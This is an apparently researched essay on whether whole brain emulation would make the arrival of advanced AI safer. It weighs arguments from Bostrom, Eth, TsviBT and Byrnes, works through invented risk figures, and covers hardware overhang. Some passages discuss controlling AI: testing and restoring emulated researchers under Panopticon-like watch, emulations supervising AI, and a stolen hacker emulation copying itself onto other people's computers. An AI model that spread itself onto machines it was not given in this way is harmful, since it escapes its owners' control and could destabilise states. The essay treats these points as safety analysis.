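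That figure depends almost entirely on the speed. On the hardware estimates given earlier, a detailed emulation would struggle to exceed five times human speed, which would turn four years into 20. That would still be very useful, but much of the advantage would disappear if a rival were slightly closer behind than expected. The team could also run several copies in parallel, but each would need at least 10,000 advanced chips, and extra copies don't help much when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

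Salamon also suggests that operators could test an emulated researcher, restore the saved original, and test it again under different conditions. They could then give each emulation a narrow role in which they knew how it would behave. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design that lets guards watch every inmate. She admits that her proposal sounds dystopian and that moral objections might rule it out.

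She also argues that as computers get faster, emulated researchers would find it easier than human researchers to keep track of their experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, as better computers make dangerous AI easier to build. If computers become twice as fast, a human researcher can run twice as much AI code in an afternoon. But an emulated researcher would also run twice as fast, so the amount of code per subjective afternoon would stay the same.

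This only addresses hardware. Emulated researchers would also discover better AI algorithms faster. If they sped up safety research and the rest of AI research by the same factor, dangerous AI would arrive after about as much safety research as it would have without them. The extra time helps only if the emulations (or whoever runs them) spend more of it on safety than people do now, and can keep others from racing ahead. A single project with a long lead might manage this, but several competing projects probably wouldn't.

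### Bostrom's three advantages

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom examines three possible advantages of emulation in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and has doubts about each.

The first argument is that people would understand emulations better than other AIs, having dealt with human minds all their lives. Bostrom replies that this experience would be less useful once someone modified an emulation, and that engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. His second point looks weaker now than in 2014, because engineers train today's language models instead of specifying how they work, and struggle to explain what goes on inside them.

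Emulations might also inherit human values. But a copy may need to be more accurate to preserve someone's values than to work competently, so the first useful emulations could be partial ones with distorted personalities. Even an accurate copy would have human faults, and the person's motives might not survive the change of circumstances.

The third possible advantage is a slower transition. Emulations might use computers less efficiently than AI, which would leave less spare hardware for a sudden expansion, or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Slower change would give everyone else more time to respond. It would also make competition among several powers more likely, which Bostrom thinks is probably bad.

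80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, adapts Bostrom's considerations in its profile of the field and includes the early warning that animal emulations would give. Nobody has convincingly emulated even a worm, so that warning has not yet come.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also counts clear milestones in emulation's favour. Its examples are scanning resolution and simulation speed, which are easier to measure than an AI's general ability. But neither measures how well researchers can turn a scan into a working model, so someone tracking only these two could easily think human emulation is closer than it is.

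### Eth's comparison of three routes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a stronger case than Bostrom does. He compares de novo AI, neuromorphic AI (which borrows the brain's principles without copying a particular brain) and emulation.

He sees two opposing effects. The more an AI resembles a brain, the messier its workings are, and the harder it is to give it whatever values its makers choose. But an AI that very closely resembles a particular person's brain already has that person's values, including any compassion. The first effect applies at every degree of resemblance, while the second appears only when the resemblance is very close.

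Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. He rates de novo AI as moderately safe, neuromorphic AI as the least safe because it is messy without being human, and emulation as the safest. Bostrom also considers neuromorphic AI the worst of the three, but Eth reads him as leaning towards de novo AI as the best. The curve illustrates Eth's judgment and contains no data. It also assumes that an emulation is an accurate copy of the brain, and a partial emulation could easily be about as unsafe as neuromorphic AI.

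Eth gives several reasons for placing emulation so high. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might not matter much. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to screen for antisocial tendencies in people, and could apply the same methods to emulations. The brain's tangled design would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, so people would have more time to stop one that went wrong.

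He also observes that the world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence, and none of them has taken it over. But none of them could make a thousand copies of themselves, so the comparison works better for the first expensive emulation than for those that might follow a few years later.

His more important claim is that the first emulations might be unusually clever and conscientious, and just the right people to work on AI safety. He expects a public debate about whom to upload while the technology is new, and thinks more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical. He accepts that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves. Whoever paid for a first scan would presumably have a large say in the choice, given its cost.

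Eth admits that this selection might not last. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations are cheaper than human workers and do almost all the work. Employers would copy the most profitable ones, regardless of their ethics. Hanson expects these emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, and probably more law-abiding, all of which would help with AI safety. But the economy would be far more competitive, and companies racing to build AI might treat safeguards as optional.

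### Two transitions instead of one

Even if emulation is safer than de novo AI, emulation might not replace it. According to Eth, Bostrom's main argument for preferring AI first is that the brain's design limits how capable an emulation can become. De novo AI has no such limit, so it will eventually be more powerful, and humanity will have to get through its arrival at some point. Developing emulation first therefore means two dangerous transitions, while developing AI first means only one if it goes well, because the AI should be able to deal with any danger from emulation.

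Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 20% if de novo AI comes first. Suppose that emulation carries a risk of only 10%, and that having emulations around reduces the later risk from AI to 12%. The total risk with emulation first is then

1 − 0.90 × 0.88 = 20.8%

In this example, emulation is half as dangerous as AI and makes AI considerably safer, but the total risk is slightly higher than if AI had come first.

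If a is the risk when AI comes first and e is the risk from emulation, then emulation first is safer only if the later AI risk is below (a − e)/(1 − e). With a at 20% and e at 10%, the threshold is 11.1%, so emulations would have to remove about 44% of the risk from AI to break even. The table gives the threshold for other invented values.

| Risk from emulation | Later AI risk must be below, if AI first carries 20% | Later AI risk must be below, if AI first carries 50% |
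|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.4% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 20% | impossible | 37.5% |

Someone who is very pessimistic about AI should therefore find emulation more attractive. If developing AI first carries a 50% risk, then a 10% risk from emulation is worth accepting if it reduces the later risk from AI by about a ninth. *Superintelligence 27* reports the same pattern in Bostrom's reasoning, where promoting emulation looks better to people who doubt that humans can solve the AI control problem unaided.

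The calculation also assumes that AI, if it comes first and goes well, removes all the danger from emulation. If it left a 2% risk, the total for AI first would be 1 − 0.80 × 0.98 = 21.6%, and emulation first would be safer. Nobody can estimate any of these probabilities to within two percentage points, so the two-transitions objection doesn't settle which order is safer. It does mean that advocates of emulation have to show both that emulation is safer than AI and that emulations would make AI safer when it came.

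### How emulations might make AI safer

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect the second transition, from emulation to AI, to be milder. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over us. Controlling an AI is probably easier when the gap in ability is smaller. Emulations who were smarter than biological people would be better at working out how to control it. The team that led in emulation might also extend its lead and develop AI without racing.

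Eth goes further and considers the shift to de novo AI much riskier than the arrival of emulation, so he would probably choose a row near the top of the table, where even a small improvement in AI safety is enough. He argues that if a team of fast, exceptionally able emulations couldn't build a safe AI, biological people would be even less likely to manage it. This is persuasive if both groups face the same problem under the same pressure, but less so if emulations make the problem arrive sooner or the race tighter.

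Eth also thinks emulations could help teach an AI human values. Some proposals have an AI learn values by observing people and receiving their feedback, but people can give only a limited amount. He cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might think about a thousand times faster than people, which would let them give much more feedback.

One later advocate, who calls the argument speculative, similarly says that a digital person could supervise an AI by checking its decisions more often and more cheaply than a biological person could. But the first emulations would be far too expensive for this. Even at a dollar an hour per chip, an emulation that needed 10,000 chips would cost $10,000 an hour, and at human speed it would do no more work than an ordinary employee.

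The same advocate suggests that companies might invest less in AI because emulations could do many of the same jobs. People worried about stolen or criminal emulations would also learn to police large computers, and could use the same controls against a dangerous AI. Policing seems the more plausible benefit, because emulation owners would have their own reasons to pay for it. Investment in AI could also rise. Emulations would speed up economic growth, so AI could receive more money even with a smaller share of the economy, and companies would want AI for work that emulated people refused to do.

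### Preferring emulation and paying for it

Shulman commented in an online discussion that people at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) agreed that existential risk would probably be lower if emulation came before de novo AI. They thought a world controlled by emulations was more likely to turn out well than one controlled by an AI designed to be easy to build. Shulman added that further analysis could easily overturn this view.

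He also warned against concluding that hastening emulation was the best use of money or effort, partly because some preparations take longer than others. The theory behind safe AI may need decades of work that nobody can rush, while people could set up institutions to manage emulations fairly late. Or the institutions may take longer, because their supporters would first have to build political influence.

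Another was that scanning and neuroscience might produce powerful AI before they produced an emulation, in which case the money would mainly speed up AI. He also pointed out that if people can see emulation coming, many will prepare for it without encouragement. Someone unusually concerned about the long term might then do more good by working on whichever danger would arrive with less warning.

Even if it would be much safer for emulation to come before AI, funding emulation may reduce risk very little, as the invented numbers show. Suppose emulations would cut the later risk from AI to 6%, so that the total risk is 15.4% if emulation comes first and 20% if AI does. Now suppose a donor's money raises the chance that emulation comes first from 1% to 3%. The overall risk falls by 2% of the 4.6-point difference, or about 0.09 percentage points. If the same research also raised the risk from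 AI from 20% to 20.1%, the benefit would be gone.

The result would be very different if the money could raise the chance from 30% to 60%. This is why Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time. Salamon was least sure about this part of her argument and concluded only that trying to accelerate emulation was "at least worth investigating".

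Eth proposes speeding up research that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. He favours nanoscale neural probes, which would measure activity inside living neurons and synapses. He thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without them, while neuromorphic AI might need only a general understanding of how the brain works. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of preserved brains and separate laboratory experiments could provide enough information, and the methods that now look closest to mapping a whole brain don't use such probes, so Eth's plan may promote the wrong technology.

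### How its supporters have changed the argument

In May 2023, about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to reconsider emulation in light of recent progress in AI. Many people now expected advanced AI sooner, which made a safer alternative more appealing but left less time to develop it. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". According to the report, the strategy can work only if advanced AI isn't extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a lot, and that effort doesn't create other dangers.

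Several participants looked for shortcuts. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years. He suggested that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, could learn to interpret brain structure, and that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. That is about a fortieth of the lowest estimate given earlier, which itself relied on a microscope nobody has built. Other groups proposed rough "lo-fi" copies of a mouse. Lower accuracy would save time but weaken the main reason for expecting an emulation to share human values.

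The participants voted for three projects, which received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. First place went to a comparison of imaging methods and second to a plan for emulating a very simple set of neurons. The third project was about using brain-computer interfaces to make AI safer, which doesn't require emulation. Foresight Institute has also argued that emulation research could help people understand human nature well enough to align AI with it. On that view, the research could be useful even if AI came first.

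*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats Bostrom's reasons for thinking emulation safer, but warns that human motives include aggression and a desire for power. It mentions a workshop where participants rated emulation as potentially the most impactful way for neuroscience to help with AI safety, but the least feasible. It also considers a substitute called embodied digital twins, in which developers would train a model to imitate recordings of brain activity and behaviour, and give it a simulated body.

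Such a twin would be easier to build, but it would be a simulation, so one that had learned to imitate kind behaviour might act quite differently in a situation its training didn't cover. Recordings of brain activity would rule out some wrong models, but probably not enough to justify as much confidence as an accurate emulation would.

More recent support tends to be cautious. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) calls emulation-based AI "arguably" safer than current systems because it would have more in common with human thinking, but notes that it would raise ethical problems if it were conscious. 80,000 Hours is fairly confident that research on how to govern emulation is important, but isn't sure that speeding up the technology would be good. It knows of nobody working full time on that question.

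*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) explores the argument through a fictional company that has emulated flies, mice and monkeys and is about to try a human. Some people in the story feel reassured because humanity has mostly avoided catastrophe in teaching human values to human brains. But the company expects to adjust the connectome by trial and error until the emulation works properly. After enough adjustments, the emulation might no longer be a copy of anyone, and humanity's record with human brains would be less reassuring. The story also includes a pause in AI development before the attempt, which would give emulation time to catch up.

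Schons has become less certain that emulation would make AI safer, and in Asimov Press now gives more weight to its scientific uses. These include trying some mental health experiments on a model first and studying how the firing of neurons gives rise to personality and consciousness. Such uses don't depend on emulation arriving before advanced AI.

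## The case that emulation research would speed up other AI first

Money spent on emulation might bring another kind of AI first. Bostrom uses the term technology coupling for cases where developing one technology reliably leads to another, either because people need the second to reach the first or because it is an obvious next step. To copy a brain, researchers would have to learn a lot about how brains work, and at some point engineers might know enough to build neuromorphic AI without scanning anyone's brain. Similarly, the first aircraft designers learned from birds' wings, and later engineers built airliners without copying a bird.

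Bostrom, like Eth, considered neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or de novo AI. If he is right, a donor who funds emulation to improve safety could hasten neuromorphic AI, the most dangerous of the three.

### Why half an emulation might be worse than none

TsviBT, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of giving AI goals that people would endorse), made a detailed case for this worry in an online essay in 2026. The author isn't a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as mostly recent. The essay is surprisingly friendly to emulation itself. A faithfully copied person could increase their own intelligence and then prevent dangerous AI, and the author thinks this would probably be worth the risk. The objection is to the research, which on this view does harm unless it succeeds almost completely. The argument goes roughly like this:

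1. A useful emulation would have to think and learn like a person over long periods, so researchers would have to reproduce many different aspects of the brain.
2. Some aspects are much harder to study than others, so researchers will work them out gradually, over many years.
3. Well before the end, they will have partial emulations that contain some of what makes human brains so capable.
4. AI developers will take these results and use machine learning to fill in whatever is missing. This will give them more capable AI, but without reliably human values.
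5. A project is far more likely to stall partway than to finish, because the last problems are so hard.

The author concludes that solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad.

These percentages don't measure anything in particular or show where today's projects fall. A mouse connectome might still be within the first 5% of the way to a human emulation. Even so, the author is wary of publishing one, because it would probably make partial emulations easier to build.

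The argument depends on the chance of finishing. To use invented numbers, suppose a project that gets halfway raises the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and a finished emulation would lower it by ten. The project is then worthwhile only if its chance of finishing is above 10%. But if the project stops, others may use its results to complete the work, so the relevant chance is that anyone finishes in time, which could be quite a bit higher.

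The essay also defines partial emulation very broadly, as anything that captures an aspect of the brain that makes people so capable. Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron counts, and the term sometimes also covers the methods and knowledge behind such models. This definition makes the third step almost certainly true but the fourth harder to defend, since it isn't obvious how an AI company would use an accurate model of one neuron.

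### What AI developers could do with a partial emulation

Current models of worms and flies can't do anything useful that ordinary AI can't, so the worry is about later models. The argument for it is a dilemma. People who want emulation to prevent an AI catastrophe expect an emulated person to be able to do things that AI can't. If they are right, then at some point before the project finishes, it will have produced software with a new ability, which AI companies could copy. If they are wrong, emulation offers little advantage.

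This is a good argument against wanting emulations for their abilities, but much of the case for emulation is about values. An emulated person no more capable than existing AI might still be worth having because people could trust them more, and partial versions of that person would teach AI companies much less.

Brains also seem to have abilities that AI lacks, especially learning continually from small amounts of experience. These abilities depend on the update rules. The web summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues doesn't include learning in its minimum definition of an emulation, but an emulation without the update rules would be frozen. The author thinks an emulated human who stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model. This seems right if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, though a frozen emulation could still be valuable to neuroscientists.

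Supporters of emulation often reply that researchers would start with animals. One argued in response to the essay that an emulated mouse would almost certainly never become dangerous, however long it ran. The essay's author worries about what someone else might do with it, such as making many copies of the mouse's cortex, joining them together and training the result. The idea is somewhat plausible, because much of the cortex has a similar structure and people have far more of it than mice do. But nobody knows how to join the copies so that they do anything useful, and they would run badly on today's AI chips. A developer would probably want to find out how the cortex learns, and then write an efficient program that does the same.

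A detailed copy may not reveal this. Researchers can already read every number inside a language model, but they still have no general theory of how it thinks. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that copying a brain without understanding it is impractical anyway. He says that even the fastest computers can't simulate Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time if they model every transistor. If he is right, the danger comes mainly from research that explains how the cortex learns, and much less from brain models themselves.

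The argument about filling gaps is more convincing. In 2024, a team led by Janne Lappalainen built a model of part of the fly's visual system from its wiring and found the missing values by training the model to detect motion. This is a sensible way to study a fly, but training finds values that perform well, which may not be those in the real brain. A human emulation completed this way might behave like the original for 30 seconds, then gradually become less human as it learned. Researchers will be tempted to take this shortcut because they can't measure most of what they need from a human brain. If they do, they will weaken the main reason for trusting an emulation and show AI developers how to build on partial results.

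### Keeping the results secret

The author considers it implausible that such a large, slow project could avoid the problem by sharing nothing until it had a complete emulation. A human scan would need thousands of microscopes and a large staff, some of whom would eventually leave for other jobs. Even the news that a method works would help competitors, because they would know which approach to try.

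The author also considers a project that only copies the brain and deliberately avoids learning how it works. Such a project would still have to test its methods on small pieces of brain. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could copy a chunk of cortex before that.

Secrecy would weaken the case for emulation as a safer technology, which relies partly on visible animal emulations giving people years of warning. A project that hid its animal results to keep them from AI companies would also hide them from governments and from the researchers best placed to find its mistakes. A project could publish its general progress and withhold its data and methods, but most neuroscientists are used to publishing them.

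### Byrnes's defence of brain mapping

Byrnes agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a full human emulation. His default guess is that anyone who announces work on emulation will do something harmful, though he holds it weakly and would want to hear the details. But he thinks some kinds of connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, would do more good than harm, and he has defended them since at least April 2023.

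Byrnes's argument relies on a distinction between two parts of the brain. The cortex runs what he thinks is a fairly uniform learning algorithm, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain much of the machinery for innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. Reinforcement learning has a similar division between a reward function, which defines success, and a separate program that learns how to achieve it. Byrnes says AI developers mostly ignore what the reward function should be, because they can make AI more capable without answering that question. He wants people to fund work on it deliberately because he doesn't expect progress to happen by itself.

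He thinks a brain-like AI could be kind if its makers knew how human kindness works. The relevant circuits consist of a few thousand groups of neurons, and scientists carefully characterise about ten of them a year, so at that rate characterising them all would take centuries. A connectome could help scientists choose which groups to study first, though it wouldn't show directly which ones produce compassion.

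Byrnes expects such a map to reveal little about how the cortex learns. Researchers already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as the MICrONS map, so a whole-brain map would probably add little. A connectome also captures a single moment, whereas learning involves change over time. He worries less about someone extracting what an animal knows than about someone discovering how it works out something new.

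This is a plausible defence, but the benefit is uncertain too. Byrnes works on AI that would learn in roughly the way brains do, and a map of human drives might not help much with AI built differently. He says a basic human connectome might not be ready until 2040 or 2050, and researchers would then need years to interpret it. If advanced AI arrives before then, the map will come too late to help or harm.

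The author replies that a project aiming at human emulation would also map the cortex and publish everything together, but concedes that the essay isn't mainly about connectomics and that mapping alone wouldn't produce an emulation. Someone persuaded by Byrnes could partly avoid the problem by funding maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first.

The second reply is that research that safely avoids the core of intelligence probably can't solve alignment. Reflective stability is the problem of making sure a mind's values survive as it learns and changes. TsviBT thinks people who work on alignment have never understood this problem, because they take it to be about guarantees. On this view, a highly capable mind gets new knowledge through a process that involves deep change, so knowing which neurons produce compassion in a person doesn't explain what would happen to compassion in a mind that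 keeps transforming itself.

Byrnes thinks this standard is too strict. Each generation hands over control to the next without proving that its children's values will stay the same, and he would be satisfied with an AI that had a similarly good disposition. The author answers that children have human values because they are human, and that giving such values to a new kind of mind is a different problem.

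### Delaying AI or preparing for it

Both of them would like more time before advanced AI and better preparation for it, but they differ greatly on how much of one they would give up for the other. The author thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it much further. The author's rough example of a bad trade is a project that shortens a 30-year pause to 28 years and raises the chance of solving alignment within ten years by 0.1%. The author is especially suspicious of people who promise a lot of safety for a little acceleration, because funders have believed such promises before and paid for harmful work.

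Byrnes thinks advanced AI is somewhat more likely to arrive within 20 years than after, and that nobody will stop basic research on it everywhere. Someone will therefore have to solve alignment eventually, and some of the research takes decades. He accepts that his preferred project might speed up AI slightly. He would make large but not unlimited sacrifices to avoid this, and he wants people to judge each project on its merits.

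A supporter of emulation also objected that AI companies are making rapid progress without any help from brain research, so a few extra ideas will hardly matter if nobody restrains them. The author answers that the ideas would matter during a pause, because it would be very hard to stop people developing better algorithms on small computers. A publicly funded emulation project could then become AI research under another name. This reply is reasonable, but it means the argument is weaker while AI companies remain largely unrestrained.

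### What neuroscience has contributed to AI so far

Almost every modern AI system uses artificial neural networks, which engineers first based on a simplified picture of the brain. Computer vision is the clearest later example of engineers drawing on neuroscience. Around 1960, experiments on cats revealed neurons that respond to edges in one small part of the visual field, and others that combine these signals. Engineers borrowed this general idea for the convolutional networks of the late 1980s, in which layers of simple detectors feed into more complex ones. But they changed it freely, for example by making each detector use the same connection strengths everywhere in the image, which brains have no known way of doing.

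Learning from rewards is a more doubtful example. In temporal-difference learning, a program estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects the estimate whenever things turn out better or worse than expected:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the current situation, r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error. In 1997, neuroscientists reported that dopamine neurons behave much like this error. They fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive. The algorithm was nearly ten years old by then and came from psychology and mathematics, although people often cite it as something AI learned from the brain. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman has argued that in the standard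 examples, ideas have mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience.

An April 2026 memo on emulation and AI classifies 20 important AI innovations by how much neuroscience influenced them. Neuroscience strongly influenced two, the neural network and convolutional networks, and the more recent of those two dates from 1989. It weakly influenced five and had no influence on the other 13, which include the transformers behind language models.

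Counting innovations equally probably understates the importance of neural networks, since most of the others are improvements to them. Even so, the record suggests that further neuroscience would add little. According to the essay, AI has taken little from neuroscience so far because neuroscience is hard and hasn't made much progress. Nobody yet has a complete map of a mammal's brain or a reliable set of update rules. The record is therefore good evidence about ordinary neuroscience, but weaker evidence about a project that came close to emulating a person.

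### Companies looking for the brain's algorithms

Some investors expect brain research to become more useful to AI. Flourish, a startup backed by Jeff Bezos, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). Its founders want to build AI that keeps learning after training and uses about as much energy as a human brain. bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026) gives the target as 50 watts or less and reports that the company admits it has no results to show yet.

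Flourish resembles the kind of company the essay's author fears. According to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, the company's scientists are studying cortical columns, small units of cortex that many researchers think repeat the same basic circuit, and are buying electron microscopes for the work. They hope to turn what they find into mathematical principles that run on silicon chips. They are also designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories, so that an AI could learn while in use. The company expects a full artificial counterpart of the human brain to take seven to ten years, but plans to sell its first products much sooner.

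The same article cites research in which a fruit fly's network was ten times as efficient as a transformer. The article doesn't describe the task or the measure of efficiency, so the claim is hard to assess. A network could easily beat a transformer at something flies do well without being a better basis for general AI.

Flourish shows that AI developers would be keen to use findings from emulation research, which supports the essay's fourth step. It doesn't show that the findings would help them. Donating to emulation may also do less harm than it otherwise would, because Flourish plans to study the cortex with or without the donation. The essay's author partly agrees, saying that an emulation project could add little danger, and might even be worth rushing, if Flourish or a similar group had already worked out the brain's most dangerous algorithms. Until then, the author thinks a second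 project would still make things worse.

### The estimate of one day

The April 2026 memo also estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. Its author, who thinks emulation will probably come too late to matter, worked the figure out in an appendix written mostly by Claude, an AI model. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the investment's share of relevant neuroscience:

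time saved = T × f × M / (S × T) = f × M / S

T is the number of years until advanced AI, f is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, M is the investment, and S is yearly spending on neuroscience that could help AI. T cancels out because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the $100 million a smaller share of total spending.

| | Low | Central | High |
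|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The appendix labels the last row as the acceleration "per year of AI timeline", which must be a mistake if T cancels out. If AI were ten years away, taking the label literally would give an acceleration of about eight days, which is still small.

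The 3% is a judgment based on the list of innovations and on spending. AI companies and researchers spend perhaps $100–200 billion a year, compared with $2–4 billion for computational and related neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of the spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding it. But companies often neglect research that takes a long time to pay off or that competitors could copy freely, so low spending is only moderate evidence of low value.

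The spending figures are also inconsistent. The second row of the table uses $1–2 billion a year, half the amount used to justify the 3%. Elsewhere, the memo uses about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience, a figure from the 2025 emulation report. The central estimate rises to about two days with $0.5 billion and falls to less than half a day with $3 billion, but neither changes the conclusion much.

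The assumption that progress comes in small, steady amounts matters more. The appendix tests it by supposing that neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of producing a breakthrough that brings AI forward by five years. At $1.5 billion a year, $100 million is 0.67% of a decade's spending, so a project of that size would have about a 0.13% chance of causing the breakthrough. This gives an average speedup of about two and a half days. If the project's chance were instead estimated at 1%, the average would be 18 days, and at 10% it would be six months.

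The essay's author thinks emulation research is much more likely than other neuroscience to produce such a breakthrough, because a project aiming at emulation has to find out how the brain produces intelligence, while most neuroscientists work on narrower questions. The author could well be right about a project on update rules. A mouse connectome looks closer to ordinary neuroscience, and if Byrnes is right about the cortex, it might be less useful to AI developers than the average project. The estimate is also lower for slow projects like connectomes, because results that arrive after advanced AI wouldn't speed it up.

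Byrnes's trade looks attractive if it loses only around a day of safety research. In Beckstead's example, each lost year of that research added 0.125 percentage points to the risk from AI, so a lost day would add about 0.0003. A $100 million mapping project would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than that. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the threshold would be about 0.03 points.

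But $100 million is far too little to pay for a human emulation, and the essay is mainly about projects that get much further. By the same formula, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about ten weeks and $100 billion by two years. The formula isn't reliable for sums that large, because they far exceed current spending on the relevant neuroscience. Still, two years is the loss in the essay's example of a bad trade. The memo's estimate is therefore fairly reassuring about one mouse connectome, but not about a crash programme to emulate a person.

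## The case that emulations would themselves be dangerous

An accurate human emulation could be dangerous even if a crash programme produced it before anyone turned the research into another kind of AI, and even if the person it copied was kind and sensible. Its owners could run thousands of copies, rivals could steal it, and a government could staff an army with it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, looked for predictable features of emulation that could make it catastrophic, and for policies that might make it safer. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies mature.

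### Why it matters which technology arrives last

The first emulation can't run until computing, scanning and neuroscience are all mature, and by then two of them may have been ready for decades.

Eckersley and Sandberg broadly think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its impact would be more gradual. If it comes late, there could be a large hardware overhang, with enough spare computing power to run huge numbers of copies as soon as the program works.

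As an invented example, suppose all the world's computers together could run ten copies of an emulation today, and that computing power doubles every two years. After 40 years, or 20 doublings, they could run about ten million. The table compares a world where the program works today with one where researchers need another 40 years to finish the same program.

| Years from now | Copies the world can run if the program works today | Copies if it works only in 40 years |
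|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 320 | 0 |
| 20 | about 10,000 | 0 |
| 30 | about 330,000 | 0 |
| 40 | about 10 million | about 10 million |

Both worlds end up with the same capacity. But in the first, people have had decades to pass laws, notice abuses and learn how emulations behave, starting when there were too few to do much harm. In the second, there could be no emulations one month and about ten million the next, possibly all copied from a handful of individuals. Owners wouldn't give every computer to emulations, but even a tenth of the computers would run a million copies.

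An overhang could in principle also make emulations very fast. But even ten times human speed would be difficult on the hardware described earlier, so the extra computing power would probably go mostly to running more copies.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how big the overhang might be. He generated 100,000 possible futures from guesses about how much detail an emulation needs, how large project budgets would be, and how fast each technology would improve. For each future, he counted how many emulations a million dollars would run when the first one arrived, because emulations start to compete with human workers at around a million dollars each.

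Computers were the last technology to arrive in 56% of these futures. The overhang can't be large in those cases, because someone has only just become able to afford one copy. When neuroscience (35%) or scanning (8%) came last, a million dollars typically paid for fewer than a thousand copies, but in the most extreme quarter of those cases it paid for several billion.

The extreme results deserve little weight. They depend on how much computing a dollar will buy late this century, and Sandberg's 90% range for 2100 spans 37 powers of ten. He also left out the cost of energy, although in most of his futures an emulation uses far more power than a brain. With different historical data, the extremes were much less dramatic, but computers came last in only 32% of futures. He describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses.

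If the earlier estimates of the computing power required are right, a large cluster of today's chips could already run a detailed emulation. Computers would then not be the last technology to arrive, and a hardware overhang would already be building up. If computing power doubles every two years, finishing the science one year sooner would reduce the number of copies people could run at the start by about 30%. This benefit of hurrying is real but modest, and getting it would require funding scanning and neuroscience rather than faster chips.

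The overhang also creates a problem for Salamon's case for emulation. Her leading team gets thousands of years of thinking out of a four-year lead only if it has plenty of fast hardware on the first day. So emulated safety researchers would be most useful under conditions close to those that Eckersley and Sandberg consider most dangerous.

### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg add that it may be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations. But the overhang is dangerous because there could be so many emulations at once, so the benefit makes more sense if it comes from having many different people. If scanning is the last step, the first scan could start running as soon as it's finished, and everyone who wants an emulation would have to copy the same few people. But if thousands of scans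 are already waiting when neuroscientists work out how to run them, the first emulations could be as varied as the volunteers. One person's flaws would then matter less, and one owner would be less likely to control all the emulations.

However, Sandberg's model suggests a serious drawback when neuroscience comes last, because a breakthrough can then arrive suddenly, perhaps after decades in which the public saw no progress and stopped paying attention.

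| Last to arrive | Warning | Variety of the first emulations | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | long, since smaller animals come first | potentially wide | small |
| Scanning | some, since scanning speed is easy to measure | narrow | possibly very large |
| Neuroscience | little | potentially wide | possibly very large |

Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario than the one about slow processors. A practical objection is that if each scan costs billions of dollars and destroys a brain, nobody is likely to collect thousands of scans before knowing whether they can be made to run. Collecting that many would require much cheaper scanning and many people willing to donate their brains after death.

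### Stolen computers and open research

The danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights over computing power. If computing power is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise international politics.

Emulations could cause a war if computers are insecure. A thief with an emulation of one skilled hacker could run it on other people's machines, use it to break into more, and run more copies there. A country's own chips would then no longer limit how many emulations it could run, so its rivals couldn't estimate the number from the chips it bought and the electricity it used. A government also couldn't be sure that its own data centres wouldn't be working for its enemies within a week. A government that feared this might attack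 before the gap in numbers grew, which could start a major war, possibly one from which humanity never recovered.

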